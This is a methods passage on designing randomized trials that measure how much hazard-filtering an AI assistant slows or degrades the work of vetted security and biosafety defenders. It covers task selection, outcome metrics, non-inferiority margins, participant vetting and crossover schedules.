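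Dilution also happens within a task. The fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* found that analysts at a university spent much of a shift copying values between systems and waiting, and only a small fraction of it deciding whether alerts were real intrusions. If an alert takes 24 minutes of gathering evidence and 6 minutes of judgment, and filtering slows only the judgment by 30%, the alert takes 31.8 minutes instead of 30, which is 6% longer. A trial that gives participants the evidence already gathered would instead find a slowdown close to 30%. Multiplying that 30% by the time analysts spend on whole alerts, including the copying, would greatly overstate the loss, so the diary and the trial have to measure the same unit of work.

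As assistants take over routine work, judgment will make up more of the analyst's remaining work. The assistant in that fieldwork gathered the evidence itself. The researchers estimate that it saved its most frequent users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, though they relied on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. If gathering evidence fell from 24 minutes to 6 in the example, the same 1.8-minute delay would make the alert take 15% longer to handle.

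People with a stake in the result could choose tasks that suit their interests, perhaps without realizing it. A developer might favor incident summaries, which draw mostly on the case file, while a critic of filtering might favor obscure malware. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends disclosing any support from a company whose product is under test, partly because such support can influence task selection. Researchers can limit this bias by preregistering the candidate list, the ratings, the weights and the method of drawing tasks.

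### Difficulty, and tasks the AI finishes alone

A trial can't show a difference between the assistants on a task so hard that nobody succeeds with either one, or so easy that everybody does. The loss from filtering is easy to detect if 70% of analysts explain a script correctly with the full-knowledge assistant and 55% with the filtered one, but very hard to detect if the script is so obscure that the figures are 4% and 3%.

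Experts are not very good at predicting how hard a task will be. Hong and colleagues consulted specialists and ran pilots for the Active Site trial, yet most of its tasks were harder than expected, and few participants completed the main sequence. Cell culture was easier than they had expected. On the second day, they had to relax the pipetting standard for moving on because so few participants were meeting it.

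It is sensible to include tasks at several levels of difficulty in a defender trial. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest with easy, medium and hard challenges worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points. The hazard-dependent and control tasks should each cover the same range of difficulty. If the hazard-dependent tasks were all harder, a filtered assistant that was slightly weaker in general might fall behind only on those, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the gap to the missing knowledge.

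The organizers of that contest also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help, and researchers should do this with both assistants before a defender trial. An AI working alone may be able to complete even realistic tasks. Newer models nearly matched the best human analysts on Basque and colleagues' reverse-engineering tasks, which 39 of the 48 participants had agreed were representative of real software, as Doria and colleagues note.

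If both assistants can finish a task alone, participants will mostly pass on the output, and the time ratio will be close to 1.00. If only the full-knowledge assistant can, filtering turns a quick check into hours of work, which may be the largest loss in the trial. Dropping every task that an AI can finish alone would discard this evidence. Researchers should keep such tasks, since defenders increasingly do this kind of work, but report them separately.

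### Leakage, time limits and pilots

A task leaks when its answer was in the model's training data. In most AI studies this makes a model look better than it is, but here it can also create a false difference between the arms. Suppose researchers base a task on a real intrusion that a security company described in a public report. The full-knowledge assistant may have been trained on the report, while the filter removed it from the other assistant's data. If the full-knowledge assistant then recalls the answer, the researchers will count this as a benefit of understanding attacks.

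Writing new cases, or changing the details of old ones so that the published answer no longer fits, largely solves this problem. It also stops participants from finding the answer with a search engine. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want organizations to share libraries of tasks to spread the work of writing them, but a library that anyone can download will soon end up in training data. Study staff can also reveal answers by accident, so Zhang and colleagues kept most of the answers from the people who ran the sessions.

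Time limits can make a slowdown look smaller than it is. If analysts typically need 50 minutes with the full-knowledge assistant and 65 with the filtered one, the true time ratio is 1.30. With a one-hour limit, the typical analyst in the filtered arm would run out of time, and recording her time as 60 minutes would give a ratio of 1.20. A limit of two or three times the typical time in the pilot would avoid most of this, though it makes sessions longer and more expensive. Reverse engineering would require long sessions, since participants in Basque and colleagues' study spent an average of about 69 minutes on each challenge.

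A pilot can catch many of these problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises running the full protocol with people who will not be in the main trial, and checking whether scores bunch at the top or bottom. Basque and colleagues designed and piloted their challenges with 13 expert reverse engineers, none of whom took part in the study. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues first had a technician complete the laboratory task with the supplied materials, which showed that the task was possible but not how hard it would be for a novice. Researchers planning a defender trial should pilot its tasks with working defenders like those they plan to recruit.

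The pilot should also test difficulty with the full-knowledge assistant only. The researchers might keep tasks that between 50% and 90% of pilot participants complete to a good standard, and revise the rest. If they piloted both assistants and kept the tasks with the largest difference in performance, they would bias the trial toward finding a difference.

### Safe stand-ins and the realism they cost

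A collection of hazard-dependent tasks with model answers could be useful to an attacker. Researchers therefore need stand-ins, which are harmless materials that pose a similar problem, such as the virus in Active Site's trial. In a security trial, the analyst could work on an isolated network with a script whose damaging part no longer runs, and assess a flaw in a program the researchers wrote for the trial. In a biology trial, the outbreak could be fictional, and the reviewer of the DNA order could see the screening software's description of the match instead of the sequence.

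Specialists should then review the tasks, answers and scoring materials together, because facts that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorized publication. Researchers running a defender trial would also have to protect the chat logs, because the full-knowledge assistant's answers could reveal more than the tasks themselves. They could publish the control tasks in full, describe the hazard-dependent ones in general terms, and let vetted outsiders inspect the rest.

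Stand-ins can remove the difference between the assistants that the trial is supposed to measure. Neither assistant has read anything about a fictional pathogen, so the full-knowledge assistant has little advantage in identifying it. If the stand-in is a harmless relative of a dangerous pathogen, the filter may have left in the text about it, so both assistants know it well. Either way, the time ratio moves toward 1.00 and the filter looks harmless. The experts should therefore rate the stand-in version of each task, not the real work it is based on. Stand-ins are probably a bigger problem in biology than in security, where a disabled script can still contain a recognizable attack technique. One remedy is to use a real, well-documented past outbreak with the details altered, and ask only what a health agency should do about it.

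Trials lose some realism because researchers have to divide work into manageable pieces. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their participants completed separate steps, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into a whole project. Similarly, an incident responder who receives one tidy case at a time doesn't face the interruptions and half-finished investigations of a real shift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, working on a cybersecurity study, said of such tasks that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

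Researchers can at least find out how much realism they have lost. Another interviewee suggested asking specialists before the trial how well the tasks represent the real work, and registering what different results would imply outside the study. Participants can also judge the tasks afterward, as they did in Basque and colleagues' study. If most outbreak investigators said the samples did not resemble their own work, a small loss in their productivity would be weak evidence that filtering does them little harm.

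## Measuring lost speed, accuracy and completeness

Filtering could slow a defender down, lead her into wrong decisions or leave gaps in her finished work. A trial needs to measure each loss separately, because an assistant that is worse in one respect can look better in another.

### Speed

Subtracting one arm's average time from the other's gives a figure that is hard to interpret, because a six-minute delay matters far more on a ten-minute alert than on a ten-hour investigation. Researchers therefore usually compare the logarithms of the times:

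Time ratio = exp(mean log time with filtered assistant − mean log time with full-knowledge assistant)

On a log scale, going from 10 minutes to 12 counts the same as going from 100 to 120, because both are 20% increases. The exponential function (exp) then converts the difference in log times back into a ratio of times.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used this method in a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could. For a defender trial, the same statistical model would be:

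log(time) = α + β × filtered + δ × log(forecast) + error

"Filtered" is 1 for a task done with the filtered assistant and 0 otherwise. The forecast is the participant's estimate, made before the assignment, of how long the task would take her unaided. Including it removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. The time ratio is exp(β). If the estimate of β is 0.14 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.05, its 95% interval is 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.042 to 0.238. Applying exp to all three numbers gives a time ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.27.

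This ratio describes a typical task and can understate the total hours lost. Suppose ten tasks take an hour each with the full-knowledge assistant. With the filtered one, nine still take an hour, but the tenth takes four because the analyst misses something important. The log method gives a time ratio of 1.15, but the total time rises by 30%, from 10 hours to 13. The two figures agree only if times scatter around the model's predictions in the same way in both arms. Filtering may well break that condition, since a missing fact might do no harm on most tasks and a great deal on one. Reporting the ratio of average times as well is safer. Becker and colleagues did this as a check, and it made little difference in their trial.

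Researchers also have to decide when to stop timing each task. Becker and colleagues included the time programmers spent revising their work after a colleague reviewed it, which averaged 15 minutes on tasks with AI and 9 on tasks without. A defender trial that stopped timing at the first submission would miss this extra time. It also shouldn't rely on participants' impressions of their own speed, because the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster.

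### Unfinished tasks

Some participants will run out of time, and leaving them out of the average can hide most of the loss in speed. Suppose five analysts in each arm have two hours for a task. With the full-knowledge assistant, they take 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 minutes, an average of 70. With the filtered assistant, three finish in 60, 70 and 85 minutes, and two don't finish. The three finishers average about 72 minutes, so filtering seems to have slowed the work by only about two minutes.

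The restricted mean time avoids this by counting everyone up to a fixed limit:

Restricted mean time = average of (time taken or the limit, whichever is smaller)

With the two unfinished tasks counted as 120 minutes each, the filtered arm averages 91 minutes, 21 more than the full-knowledge arm. Hong and colleagues used this method to calculate that novices with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, even though many participants never succeeded. The difference depends on the time limit, so researchers must choose the limit in advance. It still understates the loss, as any measure based on capped times does.

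Completion time is harder to measure for people who stop early. If an analyst has to leave after 40 minutes to collect a child from school, researchers know only that she needed more than 40 minutes to finish the task. Survival methods, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study, can use that partial information, but they assume that her leaving had nothing to do with how the work was going. That assumption fails if an analyst gives up because her assistant is useless, so researchers should count her as having used the full time allowed.

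Researchers can test how much missing times affect a result. About 12% of the tasks in Becker and colleagues' trial had not gone through review when the study ended, so nobody knew how long the revisions would take. The team filled the gaps with averages, then tried extreme assumptions that favored one condition and then the other. The estimated slowdown was 14% under one extreme and 23% under the other, so the missing times could not have changed the main finding.

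### Accuracy

For tasks that end in a decision, such as whether a file is malicious, the basic measure is:

Accuracy difference = share of correct decisions with filtered assistant − share with full-knowledge assistant

This figure can be zero when the filter has done serious harm. Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. With the full-knowledge assistant, she misses 1 attack and raises 9 false alarms. With the filtered one, she misses 4 attacks and raises 6 false alarms. She is right 90 times out of 100 in both cases, but she now misses 40% of the attacks instead of 10%. Researchers should therefore report two error rates:

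- Missed-threat rate = missed threats ÷ all real threats
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless cases

Bono's phishing trial shows how a combined score can mislead. When he assumed that the AI agent made mistakes, analysts with the agent still had an F1 score 48% higher than the control group's. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Only 42% of the emails that the control group called malicious really were, compared with 88% in the agent group. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails and the agent group caught 70%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A security manager who saw only the F1 score would not know that the agent might be letting more attacks through.

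Researchers who need a single number can weight each error by the harm it does. Bono's participants earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one, because a missed attack usually harms a company more than a false alarm. Under the same weights, the analyst's errors on the 100 alerts add up to 13 with the full-knowledge assistant (4 × 1 + 9) and 22 with the filtered one (4 × 4 + 6). The right weights depend on the job. A biosafety officer who wrongly halts an experiment may waste months of work, so her false alarms might deserve more weight than an email analyst's.

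### Completeness

Much of a defender's work ends in a document, and a document can be accurate in everything it covers while leaving out something vital. For these tasks:

Completeness = required elements present ÷ required elements in the scoring guide

Experts should write the scoring guide before the trial, and an element should count only if it is correct. Graders should record unsupported claims separately. Otherwise, an assistant could raise its score by padding its answers with guesses, because wrong guesses would lose no points.

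Two graders won't always agree on whether an element is present. Simple agreement makes them look more consistent than they are, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of consistency, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark 80% of the elements as present, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises setting a minimum level of agreement beforehand, and gives 0.70 as an example for a related measure that suits total scores. It also recommends training graders and checking for drift, since people often become stricter or more lenient as they grade.

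Poor grading makes a filter look less harmful than it is. If graders mark one in ten present elements as missing and one in ten missing elements as present, a real gap of 15 percentage points between the arms shrinks to 12.

### When leaving things out saves time

An analyst may work faster with a filtered assistant because it doesn't mention something she should check. Suppose she is investigating an intrusion, and the full-knowledge assistant tells her that this type of attacker often leaves a hidden way back in. She spends 18 minutes looking for one. If the filtered assistant doesn't mention this and she doesn't know to ask, she finishes 18 minutes sooner, but her report is worse.

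In an invented trial, analysts write a report with 20 required elements. Those with the full-knowledge assistant take 120 minutes on average and include 17 elements, while those with the filtered assistant take 102 minutes and include 14. The table shows these results under four rules that the researchers could have chosen beforehand.

| Rule | Full-knowledge assistant | Hazard-filtered assistant | Conclusion about filtering |
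|---|---|---|---|
| Compare time only | 120 minutes | 102 minutes | Saves 15% of the time |
| Compare elements found per hour | 8.5 | 8.2 | Lowers output by 3% |
| Add 10 minutes to repair each missing element | 150 minutes | 162 minutes | Adds 8% to the time |
| Reject the filter if completeness falls by more than 5 points | 85% | 70% | Unacceptable |

All four rules are arguable, and a researcher who picked one after seeing the results could reach almost any conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome in advance, or a combination of outcomes with weights they can justify.

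For most defensive work, the first two rules are poor choices. Comparing time alone rewards careless work, and counting elements per hour can rate a fast, incomplete report as highly as a slow, thorough one. The repair rule is better if a reviewer reliably catches what is missing. If nobody would catch it, as with a hidden way back into a network, a limit on lost completeness is better. Researchers could then accept the filter only if completeness, missed threats and time all stay within limits set beforehand. Requiring all three to pass raises the chance of rejecting a harmless filter without raising the chance of approving a harmful one by luck.

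Comparing times only among reports that reach a good standard would lose the protection of random assignment, because the filter affects which reports reach that standard. The analysts who still write a complete report with the filtered assistant are probably the most experienced, and they might have been quick with any assistant. The good reports in the other arm would come from a broader group of analysts.

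Pay also affects how people trade speed against quality. If participants earn a bonus for finishing early, they will probably check their work less and may miss more with either assistant. The bonus should reflect the balance their employers want, and it has to be the same in every arm.

### How much of the benefit survives filtering

A trial that includes an arm without AI can express the loss as a share of what the full-knowledge assistant contributes:

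Benefit retained = (filtered − no AI) ÷ (full − no AI)

The benefit retained is the filtered assistant's average improvement over no AI, divided by the full-knowledge assistant's average improvement. Suppose a task takes an average of 100 minutes without AI, 78 with the full-knowledge assistant and 84 with the filtered one. The benefit retained is then (84 − 100) / (78 − 100), or 16 / 22, about 73%. Medical researchers use the same ratio to compare a new drug with an established one and a placebo. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation* that researchers might require the new drug to keep more than 80% of the established drug's effect.

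The ratio is easy to understand but unreliable when the full-knowledge assistant helps only a little. Suppose tasks take an average of 100 minutes without AI, 99 with the filtered assistant and 98 with the full-knowledge one. The filtered assistant then retains 50% of the benefit. If chance had moved the full-knowledge average to 99 minutes, the figure would be 100%. It would be 200% at 99.5 minutes, undefined at 100 and −100% at 101.

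A larger sample helps, but ordinary confidence intervals can still be badly wrong. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends Fieller's theorem, which gives an interval with two finite ends only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. For a 95% interval in a large trial, the benefit of the full-knowledge assistant must be at least about twice its standard error. Otherwise, the result may exclude only a narrow range of values, or none at all, which correctly reflects how little can be learned from the data. According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

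The ratio can be imprecise even when the assistant's benefit is clear. In the example with times of 100, 78 and 84 minutes, suppose the arms are equal in size and each saving has a standard error of 5 minutes. The full-knowledge assistant's saving of 22 minutes is more than four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that it helps. But Fieller's method gives an interval of 33% to 123% for the share of the benefit retained, so the filter might have removed two-thirds of the benefit or made the assistant slightly better. If the full-knowledge assistant saved 4 minutes with the same standard error, the interval would have no finite ends.

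Researchers should report the time saved by each assistant in every case, and treat the ratio as a supplement. Franz warns that publishing the ratio only when its interval is finite can make the true confidence level much lower than the stated one.

An arm without AI is also difficult to run because people increasingly refuse to work that way. In its follow-up to the programming trial, METR (2026) estimated that newly recruited programmers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speedup could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. If defenders also withheld the tasks on which they most want AI, the trial would underestimate the benefit in the denominator, and its estimate of the benefit retained could be far from the true value.

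### An upper bound on lost speed, and how errors break it

Existing trials can suggest how large the loss might be before anyone runs a defender trial. Microsoft's security professionals finished 22% sooner with an assistant, so they needed 0.78 times as long as people without one. If filtering removed all of that help, their time would return to 1, and the time ratio would be 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28. More generally, if s is the share of time that the full-knowledge assistant saves and R is the benefit retained:

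Time ratio = (1 − R × s) ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 0.22 and half the benefit retained, the ratio is 0.89 / 0.78, or about 1.14. The upper bound, reached when all the benefit is lost, depends heavily on the task. It is 1.11 where an assistant saves 10% of the time and 2.00 where it saves half. One task in a set could therefore have a much higher bound than the 1.28 calculated for the whole set.

The bound assumes that a filtered assistant is no worse than no assistant, which would be true if defenders could tell at once when it was no use and ignore it. But a confident wrong answer can send an analyst after the wrong cause, and she may then take longer than if she had worked alone. In Becker and colleagues' study, programmers took 19% longer with AI that nobody had deliberately weakened. If a filtered assistant slowed analysts by as much, while the full-knowledge one saved them 22% of their time,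 the time ratio would be 1.19 / 0.78, or about 1.53.

The same problem affects accuracy, as the false verdicts in Bono's trial showed. A developer therefore cannot assume that defenders with a filtered assistant will do at least as well as they would with no assistant.

### Showing that a loss is acceptably small

When researchers compare two assistants, they can use a difference test or a non-inferiority test. As *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains for medicine, the tests start from opposite assumptions, which the data may or may not overturn. For lost speed, those starting assumptions are:

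- Difference test: the time ratio is 1
- Non-inferiority test: the time ratio is at or above the margin

A difference test starts from the assumption that the filter has no effect, and a small or noisy trial often fails to reject that assumption even when it is false. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds that a novice would complete the main laboratory sequence, their trial would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

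A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the filter causes an unacceptable loss. Researchers conclude that the loss is acceptable only if the whole 95% interval for the time ratio lies below the margin. They don't need to rule out a large speedup, since one that left quality unchanged would not be a problem. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 1.10.

| Time ratio | 95% interval | Difference test | Non-inferiority test |
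|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.97 to 1.05 | No significant difference | Loss is acceptable |
| 1.08 | 0.94 to 1.24 | No significant difference | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.08 | Significantly slower | Loss is acceptable |
| 1.21 | 1.12 to 1.30 | Significantly slower | Not shown to be acceptable |

The difference test does not distinguish between the first two results, although only the first rules out a 10% slowdown. In the third, the filter slows people down, but by less than the researchers had agreed to accept, and they should report both facts. In the fourth, the whole interval lies above the margin, so the trial has shown that the loss is too large.

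### Justifying the margin

The choice of 1.10 over 1.05 or 1.30 needs justification. The US drug regulator FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out a method based on two quantities. M1 is the entire benefit that the established treatment can be relied on to provide, and M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept.

The FDA's example is reteplase, a heart attack drug that researchers compared with an older one, streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The FDA took the cautious end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M1. It then decided a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. Reteplase met this standard and went on the market.

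The same steps would work for an assistant. Suppose earlier trials show that it saves 22% of an analyst's time, with a lower confidence limit of 14%. Losing the whole 14% would give a time ratio of 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16, which is M1. If defenders insist on keeping half of that saving, the assistant must still save at least 7%, and the margin is 0.93 / 0.86, or about 1.08. Keeping two-thirds, as in an example from *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*, would give a margin of about 1.05.

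Researchers can also base a margin on the point at which delay starts to cause harm. If a health agency must identify the cause of an outbreak within 24 hours and usually needs 20, a time ratio above 1.20 would make it miss the deadline in a typical case. But researchers could not use 1.20 if M1 were only 1.16. The FDA insists that M2 never exceed M1, because a treatment that does nothing could pass a trial with such a wide margin. The margin for missed threats needs its own justification and should probably be much tighter than the one for time.

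The FDA allows a larger M2 if a new drug has some other important advantage, such as greater safety. A developer could similarly argue that defenders should accept a larger loss because the filter denies help to attackers. That may be reasonable, but a trial with defenders does not measure this benefit, so the developer would need separate evidence for it. The people who would bear the loss should also have a say in the margin, since a developer that has already trained a filtered model would prefer a larger margin.

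Cost also gives researchers a reason to choose a wider margin. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, calculate that shrinking the margin from half of the established treatment's effect to a quarter can more than triple the number of participants required. Researchers who can't afford a strict margin should say that their trial is too small to settle the question rather than widen the margin to fit their budget.

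### Showing first that the full-knowledge assistant helps

Every margin based on M1 depends on the full-knowledge assistant being useful in the trial itself, not only in earlier trials. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect such a benefit "assay sensitivity." Scharpenberg and Brannath call a finding of non-inferiority "both easy and worthless" when the established treatment has no effect.

Drug researchers face this problem with antidepressants. *The Escitalopram versus Electric Current Therapy for Treating Depression Clinical Study (ELECT-TDCS)* describes a trial comparing electrical brain stimulation with an antidepressant. The researchers added a placebo group partly because up to half of antidepressant trials fail to show that the drug beats a placebo. They assigned patients to the drug, stimulation and placebo in a 3:3:2 ratio, which kept most of them in the main comparison. AI assistance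 may be just as inconsistent, since experienced programmers and reverse engineers have gained little or nothing from it in some trials.

A defender trial could therefore run its tests in a fixed order:

1. Test whether defenders work faster or better with the full-knowledge assistant than without AI on the hazard-dependent tasks.
2. If they do, test whether the loss from filtering stays within the margin.
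3. If they don't, report that the trial cannot show whether filtering preserves the benefit, however similar the two assistants look.

Some drug trials begin by testing whether the new treatment beats a placebo. The equivalent in a defender trial is comparing the filtered assistant with no AI. This comparison is worth making, but it cannot replace the first step, because the filtered assistant might beat working alone even in a month when the full-knowledge assistant performed unusually badly. The gap between the two assistants would then be misleadingly small.

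Researchers usually analyze everyone by their original assignment, including people who didn't use the assistant they received. This preserves the benefits of randomization. In a trial testing for a difference, it is also cautious, because people who switch assistants make the arms more alike. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, the same analysis can produce a false finding that the loss is acceptable. For example, if filtering truly gives a time ratio of 1.20 but a fifth of the filtered arm secretly uses a full-knowledge model, the measured ratio falls to about 1.16. Researchers using a margin of 1.18 could then approve a filter that they should reject. They should therefore also analyze the participants who kept to their assigned assistant, and be cautious about approving the filter if the two analyses disagree.

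## Recruiting vetted professionals and assigning them to assistants

Any participant in a defender trial may be assigned the full-knowledge assistant, so researchers have to vet everyone before random assignment. If they vetted only the people assigned that assistant, and a tenth of those people failed a background check or gave up on the paperwork, the two groups would no longer be comparable. The other group would still include people who would not have passed or completed the vetting.

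### Deciding who is eligible

The eligibility rules also determine whom the result describes. The table gives invented rules for a trial of incident responders and malware analysts.

| What researchers check | Example of a rule | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The organization does protective work and agrees to the trial | Business registration and a manager's letter |
| Role | At least half of working time goes to incidents or malware | Job description and a one-week diary |
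| Experience | At least two years in the role | Employment record and a short practice case |
| Identity | The participant is the person the employer named | Photo ID compared with a live picture |
| Clearance to see full-knowledge output | An independent reviewer approves the person for the trial's subject | Background check and a signed agreement not to copy answers |

Researchers should check participants' experience separately, because a job title does not always reflect it. Many of the administrators in Bono and Xu's trial, for example, were fairly new to device management. Researchers should clear participants only for the subject of the trial, since a malware analyst does not need to see virology answers.

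Strict vetting rules can make a sample less representative. If researchers required a government security clearance, they would recruit mostly civil servants and contractors, and they would learn little about a hospital's security team. Paskov and colleagues heard that researchers sometimes choose a more selective sample, even though it represents the profession less well, because its members vary less or are more likely to stay in the study.

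### Verification programs as recruitment pools

AI developers have already vetted many defenders to give them models with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, the Defense Access tier covers incident response, malware analysis and similar work. Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Two higher tiers, for organizations that test systems by attacking them, require background checks.

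OpenAI calls its equivalent program Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work, and individuals who apply must pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Inviting 2,000 members would yield 100 trial participants if 5% accepted.

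For biology, Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted researchers can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, where they work, that they have authority to apply, and that the research fits their institution's mission. The approved uses include general drug research and science education as well as vaccine development, public health and biosafety, so many members will not be defenders.

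Membership doesn't replace the trial's own checks. Once Anthropic has approved an organization, an administrator usually decides which employees get access, though on Anthropic's Team plans every user gets it. Anthropic suggests giving Defense Access to developers and others who do "security-adjacent work", as well as to the security team. A member may therefore work for a well-vetted company without ever having investigated an intrusion.

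Both companies also limit members mainly to security work for their own organizations, so a trial with simulated incidents might not qualify. Researchers who run the two assistants on their own servers would avoid this problem, because they would use the programs only to recruit participants. A trial of blocking would need the developer's permission. Daybreak members can turn the reduced refusals on or off for a single request, so researchers could randomize that setting while keeping the model the same. They would have to choose the model carefully, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue tier members.

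### The bias that members bring

People usually join these programs because ordinary safeguards interfere with their work. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic told cybersecurity professionals to apply if its classifiers blocked their work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) recommends the more specialized model only to defenders who still get refusals after joining. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers select institutions a less restricted service.

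Members therefore probably do more hazard-dependent work than other defenders and have built their habits around assistants that help with it, so filtering may slow them down more. Suppose it adds 30% to members' working time and 10% to everyone else's. If members make up three-quarters of the trial but only a tenth of the profession, the average slowdown is 25% in the trial and 12% across the profession.

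Members may also want the trial to show a loss, because that result would support their case for keeping access. Someone who suspects she has the filtered assistant might give up on it sooner than she would at work. Reweighting the results to match the profession wouldn't correct for this behavior, because it adjusts only for the mix of people.

The pools leave out different people. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, so government defenders may be scarce in its cyber program. OpenAI asks biology applicants about their controls against insider misuse, including a named person responsible for monitoring it. A large vaccine company can provide these more easily than a county health laboratory.

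Researchers should recruit some defenders from outside the programs, perhaps through professional associations or a staffing agency like the one Microsoft used, and estimate the slowdown separately for members and nonmembers. If a developer sends the invitations, the researchers should draw the names at random so that the developer can't favor customers it expects to be satisfied. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI safety tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers should describe how they recruited any people they compare with a model. Researchers running a defender trial should describe their recruitment too, and report how many people declined and why.

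### Three ways to assign assistants

The simplest scheme is to give each person one assistant for the whole trial. Researchers group participants by job and AI experience, then randomly give half of each group the filtered assistant and half the full-knowledge one. People get faster with practice, but this happens in both arms. Because nobody switches, experience with one assistant can't affect a person's results with the other.

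The main threat to the trial is that colleagues share answers. If two malware analysts on the same team use different assistants and compare notes, knowledge from the full-knowledge assistant reaches the filtered arm, and the measured productivity loss from filtering shrinks. Assigning whole teams to one assistant would prevent this, but teams differ in skill and workload, so the trial would need more people.

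In a crossover design, each person uses both assistants, which usually means that fewer people are needed. Researchers randomly choose which assistant a participant starts with, give her one set of tasks, then switch her to the other assistant for a different set. Half the participants work in each order, so the effect of practice cancels out. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with the full-knowledge assistant, filtering adds 6 minutes and practice saves 10 minutes in the second half:

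- Full-knowledge assistant first: 60 minutes, then 56 with the filtered one, so filtering appears to save 4 minutes.
- Filtered assistant first: 66 minutes, then 50 with the full-knowledge one, so filtering appears to cost 16 minutes.

The average of −4 and 16 is 6 minutes, which is the true loss.

Carry-over doesn't cancel out in the same way. An analyst who learns about an attack technique from the full-knowledge assistant in the morning still knows it when she switches in the afternoon. If that saves her another 4 minutes, the filtered task takes 52 minutes instead of 56, and the average loss falls from 6 minutes to 4. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but a week's break won't make an analyst forget a useful fact. Researchers can reduce carry-over by using different subjects in the two halves, such as email fraud and ransomware. They can also analyze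 the first half separately, before anyone has switched, though this leaves less data. Colleagues can still share answers, especially if one has already done a task that another will do later.

The remaining scheme randomizes tasks within each person. The participant first gets a fixed list of tasks and estimates how long each will take. A random draw then assigns an assistant to each task, and she switches between them as she works through the list. She uses both assistants throughout, so practice doesn't favor either one. But anything she learns from the full-knowledge assistant can help with every later task, and she may be tempted to look up an old answer. The software should therefore hide earlier conversations when a new task begins. Colleagues are also harder to keep apart, because everyone on the team regularly has access to the full-knowledge assistant.

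Carry-over is a particular worry in a trial of filtering because the assistants differ in the facts they give, and a participant can remember facts from one assistant while using the other. Switching each participant's assistant once, when the tasks move to a new topic, is probably safer than switching it with every task. If most of the tasks draw on the same few techniques, giving each participant only one assistant is safer still.

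### A schedule for four people and eight tasks

The schedule below is for a small crossover trial. Tasks 1 to 4 cover one subject and tasks 5 to 8 cover another. Each set contains two hazard-dependent tasks and two control tasks.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Tasks 1–4, full-knowledge | Tasks 5–8, filtered |
| Analyst 2 | Tasks 1–4, filtered | Tasks 5–8, full-knowledge |
| Analyst 3 | Tasks 5–8, full-knowledge | Tasks 1–4, filtered |
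| Analyst 4 | Tasks 5–8, filtered | Tasks 1–4, full-knowledge |

Each analyst does every task once, four with each assistant. For each task, two people use the filtered assistant and two use the full-knowledge assistant, with one person in each pair working on Monday and the other on Tuesday. An unusually hard task or a slow Monday therefore affects the results for both assistants equally. Researchers would randomly assign the four people to the four rows, shuffle the tasks within each day, and repeat the pattern with the next four people. Analysts 1 and 2 could tell the others about tasks 1 to 4 on Monday evening, so choosing four people from different employers would help.

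To randomize by task instead, researchers would mix the two assistants within each day but keep the totals equal. Flipping a coin for each task would often leave the totals unequal. With eight tasks, an analyst would get four with each assistant only about 27% of the time.

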